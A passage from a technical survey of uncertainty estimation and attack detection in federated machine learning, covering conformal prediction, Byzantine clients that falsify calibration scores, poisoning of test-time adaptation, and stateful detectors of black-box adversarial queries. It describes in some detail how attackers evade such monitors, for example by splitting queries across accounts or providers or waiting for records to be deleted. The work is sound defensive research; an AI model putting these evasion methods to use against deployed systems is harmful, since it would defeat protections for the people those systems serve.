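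FOSTER did much worse in Liao and colleagues' test than in its own paper, where its AUROC on the same kind of scenes was 0.933. It scored lower than even FedRoD, although it did slightly better than FedRoD on equally uneven CIFAR-100 data. Liao and colleagues used ten clients instead of 100 and divided the classes differently, and researchers who test a rival method may tune it less carefully. A group could not predict from either paper how FOSTER would perform on the group's own data.

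### Later detectors

Since 2025, some researchers have built detectors on large pre-trained models. In *FOCoOp* (2025), clients jointly learn text prompts for a vision-language model, which matches images with text, instead of training the whole model. Earlier prompt-learning methods that adapted to differences between clients classified images well but often failed to detect unknown ones. FOCoOp learns separate prompts for known and unknown inputs, and it improved detection without lowering classification accuracy.

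*Task Relevance-Driven Prompt Expansion for Federated Continual Learning* (2026) presents a method that detects when a client starts to receive a new group of classes. On CIFAR-100, divided into five successive tasks, it recognised every change from the third task onwards, even when each client had only 5% of a task's classes. This is not evidence that the method could recognise a single unknown query, because a detector can pool many images to recognise a new task.

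### Returning a set of labels

A system can also indicate uncertainty by returning several labels. Conformal prediction chooses the set of labels so that it contains the true one with a stated probability, such as 90%. It works with any classifier but must be calibrated on labelled examples that were not used in training. *Federated Conformal Predictors for Distributed Uncertainty Quantification* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method to clients with different data.

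Each client computes a score for each of its calibration examples, such as one minus the probability that the model gives to the true label. A high score means that the model did badly. With $K$ clients, $N$ examples in total and an allowed error rate $\alpha$, the threshold $\hat q$ is the score at this rank, counting up from the smallest:

$$\lceil (1-\alpha)(N+K) \rceil$$

Suppose four hospitals have 24 examples each and want 90% coverage. The rank is 0.9 × (96 + 4) = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 96 scores. If that score is 0.82, the set for a new patient contains every disease with a score of at most 0.82, which means a probability of at least 0.18. A patient with probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05 gets a set of two diseases. By the theorem, coverage is between 90% and 94%, since the upper limit exceeds the target by $K/(N+K)$. If all 96 examples came from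 one source, the standard formula, given in *FedCF* (2025), would use the 88th smallest score, a lower rank because it doesn't have to allow for differences between hospitals.

The clients send compact summaries of their scores, and the server uses these to estimate the threshold. Lu and colleagues found that a simpler method, averaging the clients' own thresholds, gave the wrong coverage.

A set of all labels always contains the right one, so coverage alone doesn't make a set useful. On FashionMNIST with one class per client, a FedAvg model's sets were 8.6 times as large as a centrally trained model's. Every set contained at least one label, so the FedAvg sets must have included at least 8.6 of the ten classes on average. With TCT, which follows FedAvg with training on a simpler approximation of the model, the sets were 1.1 times as large as the centrally trained model's.

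A system can also use the size of a set to decide when to refuse to answer. On photographs of 114 skin conditions, the model's top answer was right 53% of the time. Accuracy rose to 77% when Lu and colleagues discarded the half of cases with the largest sets, and to 95% when they discarded 80%. The theorem does not guarantee these accuracies.

### What the coverage figure assumes

The guarantee requires that each new patient resembles the calibration patients of one of the hospitals, and that each hospital supplies new patients roughly in proportion to its calibration data. Coverage is also an average, so four equally large hospitals could reach 90% overall with 95% coverage at three of them and 75% at the fourth.

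Several methods aim for valid coverage at each client. *Conformal Prediction for Federated Uncertainty Quantification Under Label Shift* (Plassier, Makni and colleagues, 2023) reweights the calibration examples to account for differences in how common each class is. *Efficient Conformal Prediction under Data Heterogeneity* (Plassier, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2023) constructs personalised sets under more general differences. *Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity* (2026) corrects for differences in the inputs, with a guarantee that holds as the amount of calibration data grows.

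None of this helps with an unknown disease, because a set of known diseases can never contain it. If the model spreads its probability evenly over ten diseases, each gets 0.10 and the set in the example is empty, which is a useful warning. But if the model is confidently wrong, the set contains a single wrong disease and looks especially reliable. The guarantee also fails for crafted inputs, because they do not resemble the calibration examples.

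### False calibration scores

Dishonest clients can distort the threshold for everyone. Suppose they supply 40% of the calibration scores and report zero for all of them. The server still sets the threshold at the score that 90% of the reports do not exceed. The false zeros make up 40 percentage points of that 90%, so the other 50 come from honest clients, who supply 60% of all scores. Coverage for honest clients therefore falls to 50/60, or 83%, while the nominal rate is still 90%.

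Clients that falsely report the maximum score have the opposite effect. Once they supply more than 10% of the scores, the threshold reaches the maximum and every prediction set contains every label. Kang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction*, tested both attacks with 40% of clients malicious. Their text swaps the effects of high and low scores, but their formula and results agree with the arithmetic here.

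The Rob-FCP defence has each client send a histogram of its scores. The server measures how far each histogram is from its nearest neighbours and discards the most distant ones, up to the number of dishonest clients it expects. If the server doesn't know this number, it estimates it from how well the histograms fit a common distribution. The defence requires a majority of clients to be honest.

| Data | Labels | Low false scores: coverage without defence | Coverage with Rob-FCP | High false scores: set size without defence | Set size with Rob-FCP |
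|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 82.9% | 89.7% | 10 | 2.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 82.5% | 90.3% | 200 | 43.7 |
| Sleep recordings | 6 | 83.5% | 90.1% | 6 | 1.4 |
| Pathology images | 9 | 83.7% | 90.0% | 9 | 1.3 |

Rob-FCP also comes with a theorem that bounds the drop in coverage, but the bound is useful only with enormous datasets. For ten hospitals, four of them dishonest, each with 1,000 calibration examples and a ten-bar histogram, the bound at 95% confidence allows a drop of about 13 from sampling error alone, although coverage cannot fall by more than 0.9. Each hospital would need about 70 million examples to reduce this allowance to 0.05.

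The attacks in the table are also easy to spot, because the false histograms look nothing like the honest ones. Dishonest clients could instead send histograms within the honest clients' spread, as the poisoning attacks on the trimmed mean did. Kang and colleagues argue that such histograms can move the threshold only a little, and their tests with dishonest clients that imitated honest ones support this. When honest clients differ more, false histograms can deviate further without standing out, and the server may discard a hospital whose scores are unusual only because its patients are hard to diagnose. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) continues this work and aims to reduce how much data clients have to send.

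### Adapting the model to new inputs

A system can also adapt to unfamiliar inputs instead of rejecting them. These inputs have no labels, so many methods use the model's own confident predictions as labels. One such method keeps a template for each class and moves it towards the features of new inputs that the model confidently assigns to that class. FedT3A applies this method to federated models. *Is Heterogeneity Notorious?* introduces FedICON, which uses the differences between clients during training to prepare the model for later changes in a single client's data.

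The gains are uneven. On PACS, FedT3A raised FedAvg's average accuracy from 71.5% to 75.9%, mostly by improving results on cartoons. FedTHE, which adapts personalised models, reached 77.4%, two points above FedRoD, but FedICON reached only 51.6%. On very unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 data with changed brightness, FedT3A lowered accuracy from 65.4% to 61.5%. A model that adapts to its own wrong predictions can reinforce them. All these figures come from Liao and colleagues, who developed a competing method.

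Adaptation also gives an attacker a way to change the model after training. Suppose a lender's model reduces each application to one number, with a template at −1 for "refuse" and another at +1 for "approve", and assigns each application to the nearer template. Each template is the average of ten past applications. An attacker submits ten applications at 0.2, which the model approves. The "approve" template moves to

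$$\frac{10 \times 1 + 10 \times 0.2}{20} = 0.6$$

and the boundary moves from 0 to −0.2. The model now approves an applicant at −0.1 whom it would have refused before. The attacker can repeat the process with applications just inside the new boundary. If the model adapts only to highly confident predictions, the attacker has to take smaller steps, but the boundary still moves.

This attack falls between evasion and poisoning, because queries to a deployed model change its later answers. The damage stays with the client that received the queries if each client adapts its own copy, but it can spread to all clients if they send their adapted parameters to the server for averaging.

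Researchers do not yet know how well such attacks work on federated systems. *Federated Learning with New Knowledge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods for detecting and adapting to new data, and reports that all the work it reviewed assumed trusted participants. It describes detection as the step that determines whether adaptation is needed, but a detector would probably miss the lender's attacker, since applications at 0.2 are unremarkable. A more cautious system could keep the original model, limit how far the adapted one may move from it, and regularly test both on labelled examples that no outside user supplied.

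## Spotting crafted inputs and suspicious series of queries

An adversarial example is usually an ordinary input with small changes, so a detector for unfamiliar inputs may miss it. A system can instead test each input for signs of tampering. It can also search its records for many similar queries, because an attacker who cannot see the model's parameters has to try many alterations before one works.

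### Judging a single input

An altered image may look normal to a person and still differ measurably from real images. One test adds random noise to the input, uses a trained network to remove the noise, and measures how far the result is from the input. Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, average this reconstruction error over many noise patterns:

$$R(x;\sigma) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\big\|x - D(x+\sigma\xi)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

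Here $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise, $\sigma$ is its strength, and $D$ is the network that removes it. Suppose clean inputs are single numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ is 0.5. The best possible $D$ then divides the noisy number by 1.25. The error is 0.68 for a typical input of 0.5 and 3.2 for an unusual input of 4.

Hoang and colleagues found that the error is typically larger for crafted inputs than for nearby clean ones. A detector would struggle to use this difference because it has to apply one threshold to all inputs, and a clean photograph of a crowded street could have a larger error than an altered photograph of a plain wall. Hoang and colleagues instead use the error to repair inputs. Their method searches the neighbourhood of each input for the point with the lowest error and classifies that point. They report better robust accuracy than earlier repair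 methods, even against an attacker who knows the repair step and its random numbers, but they did not study jointly trained models. The closest tests on such models are of CoPur and the manifold projection that Yao and colleagues tried. Both repair embeddings in vertical systems and do not raise alarms.

Another test changes the input slightly, for example by adding noise or adjusting the brightness, and checks whether the prediction changes. In the linear loan model, an attacker raised an application's score from −0.3 to +0.2 by shifting each feature by 0.05. If the bank adds noise of 0.25 to every feature, the score stays positive in 79% of noisy copies. But the same is true of an honest application that scores +0.2, so the test detects closeness to the decision boundary, not tampering. An attacker who shifts each feature by 0.1 reaches +0.7, and 99.7% of the noisy copies stay positive.

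The test may work better on neural networks, whose boundaries are irregular, but an attacker who anticipates the test can optimise an alteration over many transformed copies of the input. Hoang and colleagues cite evidence that such attacks greatly reduce the accuracy of repair methods that rely on randomness.

Clients with personalised models can also look for crafted inputs by comparing their models' answers to the same input. Ordinary federated averaging gives every client the same model, so there is nothing to compare. In Kim and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, personalised FedEM models were 76% accurate on clean images. If two such models made mistakes independently, at least one would be wrong on 42% of clean images, so an alarm at every disagreement would be nearly useless. Internal attacks usually fooled the other clients' models too, and those models might well agree on the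 wrong answer. Kim and colleagues did not measure disagreement, so their results do not show how well this method would work. Comparing answers would also require a client to send its customers' data to other clients, which federated learning is meant to avoid.

In vertical systems, detectors that judged single embeddings had modest success against dominating inputs and almost none against VeFIT's small alterations.

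### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed looking for the attacker's search because detecting individual crafted inputs had proved so difficult. Their detector works as follows:

1. For each account, the server stores recent queries as vectors of 256 numbers. A neural network computes these vectors and gives similar ones to images that look alike, even if somebody has rotated or brightened them.
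2. When a new query arrives, the server finds the 50 nearest vectors in the account's history and averages their distances from the new one.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the server raises an alarm, clears the history and closes the account.

They set the threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images would cause an alarm if sent in random order. Some earlier work on detecting single crafted inputs accepted a false alarm rate of about 5%.

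One standard attack needed 14,720 queries on average and caused 288 alarms. Another needed 325,200 queries and caused 6,377 alarms. Both attacks caused one alarm per 51 queries, the detector's maximum rate, because it must store 50 queries before it can check the next one. The first attacker would therefore need about 288 accounts. When attackers disguised each query with a specially trained network, alarms fell to 97.

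Closing accounts does little to stop an attacker who can easily open new ones. Blacklight, which Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, designed for this problem, compares queries from all accounts:

1. The server rounds each pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255, to one of a few levels that are 50 apart.
2. It arranges the values in one long row and takes every run of 20 consecutive values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 such runs.
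3. It computes a hash of each run, mixed with a secret random value called a salt, and keeps the top 50 hashes in numerical order as the image's fingerprint.
4. It compares the fingerprint with all stored ones and rejects the query if more than 25 hashes match those of any earlier query.

If an attacker changes every pixel value by a quarter of a unit between two queries, about 0.5% of the values move to a different level, so $0.995^{20}$, or 90%, of the runs stay the same and the fingerprints match easily. If every value changes by 2, only 44% of the runs stay the same, which gives about 22 matching hashes, too few to raise an alarm. A change of 8, the usual budget for a finished adversarial example, leaves 3% of the runs unchanged. More runs would stay the same in flat parts of a photograph, but Blacklight still mainly recognises the small steps of a search and may fail to connect the finished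 example with the original image.

In tests with five attacks on four image collections, Blacklight detected every attack. For four of the attacks, it flagged at least 95% of the queries, usually starting within the first seven. No attack succeeded within 100,000 queries when the server rejected flagged ones. The false alarm rate was below 0.1%. Li and colleagues also report that Chen, Carlini and Wagner's method flagged fewer than 2% of the attack queries, but this is mostly because that method clears its history after each alarm, which limits it to one flag per 51 queries.

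### What adaptive attacks showed

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) later got past four such defences, including Blacklight, in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*. They adapted six known attacks to learn from rejected queries roughly how different two queries must be to avoid an alarm, and then search with larger differences. For every combination of defence and dataset, at least one adapted attack succeeded almost every time, whereas the original attacks had mostly failed. Changing Blacklight's settings forced the attackers to send more queries, but these would have cost only $1 to $18 extra at the prices of online services.

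A stricter threshold flags more attack queries but also more harmless ones. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on the detection rates of a general class of stateful defences in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes part of the problem to comparing queries one pair at a time, since two harmless queries may be very similar by chance.

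Successive frames from a surveillance camera look alike, so they set off false alarms in Blacklight. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second check to address this. The method first collects similar queries using a loose threshold and some secret randomness. It then tracks, across these queries, the probability of the class that the model predicted for the first one. This probability tends to drift during an attack because each query depends on earlier answers. Once the series has at least 15 queries, the method uses a standard statistical test for correlation over time to decide whether to raise an alarm.

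In one of their tests, the method raised no false alarms on 300 harmless series, including camera frames, while Blacklight flagged every series of very similar images. But harmless use can also produce similar queries with steadily changing probabilities, for example when a camera films an approaching car or a customer tries gradually larger loan amounts. Lee and colleagues report that their method withstands Feng and colleagues' attack, but an independent test would make this more convincing. The experiments on all these defences used centrally trained models, mostly for images.

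### Where a monitor can see the search

A client with its own copy of the model can search for evasive inputs privately, so the search never appears in the victim's query log. If the training group distributes a detector for single inputs with the model, the client can test its altered inputs against that too. Chen and colleagues state that their defence does not work against an attacker who has the model.

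A monitor can still catch outsiders who send queries to a client, but this is harder when clients have identical copies of a model, because an outsider can divide a search among them. Suppose that 40 mail providers use the same spam filter, so a message gets the same answer from each. An outsider could send 50 queries to each provider, or 2,000 in total, without any possible alarm from Chen and colleagues' detector. Feng and colleagues' six attacks needed fewer than that, averaging between 67 and 1,063 queries against the same detector.

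The providers could pool their records, but Blacklight's fingerprints match only if all providers use the same salt. A malicious provider that knows the salt can check privately which alterations avoid a match. A central monitor could keep the salt secret, but the providers would have to send it their customers' messages, which would defeat the purpose of keeping data local.

In a vertical system, every query passes through the server that runs the top model and refers to a known customer. The server can therefore count repeated queries exactly, without judging similarity. A limit of ten queries per customer would leave room to resend lost messages, but would prevent an attacker who needs 100 queries per gradient estimate from completing one. The server can also check whether a repeated embedding has changed, because an honest party that resends a lost message should send the same vector,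 unless the customer's record has changed or the party adds noise on purpose.

Attacks that use one embedding for many customers need a different check. A replay attack submits the same vector under two names, so the server could compare each embedding with the party's earlier ones. This may raise false alarms when two customers have identical records, and an attacker may evade it by altering the vector slightly. A server that combines answers from separate models also receives every outside query and can compare them. It has no record of the trials a dishonest model holder runs on its own model, though the resulting input must still transfer to the other models.

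Monitoring requires keeping records, and Chen and colleagues note that storing users' queries for longer than necessary creates privacy risks. Vectors or hashes reveal less than the original images. Deleting records early also limits the privacy risk, but it helps patient attackers. An attacker who knew when an alarm was about to occur could wait until the server deleted the old queries. Avoiding 97 alarms this way would take 9,700 hours, or more than a year, if the server kept records for 100 hours, but about four days if it kept them for one hour. Blacklight deletes its records daily, and in Li and colleagues' test, the fastest attack that waited for each deletion took about three years.

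*AdvQDet* (2024) points out that attackers with several fake accounts can bypass a detector that examines each account separately. Comparing queries across all accounts solves this but requires a shared record of all users. A data party in a vertical system can less easily spread its queries across fake accounts, because it has a contract and a fixed connection to the server.

### How many alarms are true

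As with unfamiliar inputs, most alarms are false if attacks are rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of hostile queries, $d$ the share of them that the detector catches, and $a$ the share of honest queries that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)a}$$

The table assumes 100,000 queries and a detector that catches 95% of the hostile ones.

| Hostile queries | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
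|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |

A series of queries gives the server more evidence than a single query. Suppose one account in 1,000 is hostile, each account sends 50 queries, and the detector has a 5% false-alarm rate. If the server acts only after ten alarms from the same account, it catches practically every hostile account. An honest account has a 0.016% chance of reaching ten alarms, so about 86% of the accounts the server acts against are hostile. But this assumes that false alarms are independent, and an honest account sending images from a surveillance camera would cause one after another. An attacker can also avoid the rule by sending each of the 50 queries from a different account.

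Published false-alarm rates need careful reading for the same reason. The 0.1% rates for the two older detectors were measured on unrelated images, whereas real users send bursts of similar queries. Lee and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 6% on ImageNet, in a test that mixed 50 attack queries with 7,000 harmless ones. If the detector flagged 6% of the harmless queries, it raised 420 false alarms, and only 11% of all alarms were true. But they define the rate for this test as the share of flagged queries that were harmless, which would make 94% of the alarms true. That definition conflicts with their reported true-positive rate of 100%, which they define as the share of flagged queries that belonged to an attack, because the two rates should add up to 100%.

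### Responding to a flagged query

The simplest response to a flagged query is to refuse to answer it. With one hostile query in 1,000 and a 5% false-alarm rate, a bank would turn away nearly 5,000 honest customers to stop 95 hostile queries. A car that has to read a road sign cannot refuse. An attacker can also learn something about the detector from each refusal, and Feng and colleagues exploited this.

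Closing the account harms an honest customer more than refusing a single query, but the server can delay the closure to conceal which query caused the alarm. Chen and colleagues considered closing accounts only when an account's number of queries reaches a power of two. An account with up to about a million queries then has 21 possible closing times, which reveal at most $\log_2 21$, or 4.4, bits of information. They expected an attacker to need thousands of accounts to learn how the detector measures similarity. Feng and colleagues' attackers, however, needed only a rough idea of the necessary distance. Li and colleagues also considered sending attackers misleading answers, but this takes more computation, and a false alarm would give an honest customer a false answer.

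A person can review flagged queries instead. If each review takes five minutes, the 5,090 alarms in the second row of the table would take 424 hours, or about four and a half hours for each hostile query found. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the reviews would take 16 hours in total. People can judge a slightly altered photograph well because the alteration barely affects what they see. A loan officer would have to check the facts in an altered application, and nobody can judge an embedding by looking at it.

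The system could also pass flagged queries to a slower, more robust model. After a false alarm, an honest customer would still get an answer, though it would arrive later and might be less accurate. If the robust model uses randomised smoothing with 1,000 noisy copies, sending it 5% of all queries makes the average query take about 50 times as much computation. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the average computation only triples. A server that can query a model but not read its parameters could train a substitute on the model's answers and smooth the substitute. *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this, but not as a fallback for flagged queries.

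Any response to an alarm that harms the customer gives attackers a new way to cause damage. A data party that wants a competitor's customer refused could trigger the alarm by sending several different embeddings for that customer. In a vertical system, the server should therefore hold the party that sent the embeddings responsible and use other evidence to decide the customer's application.
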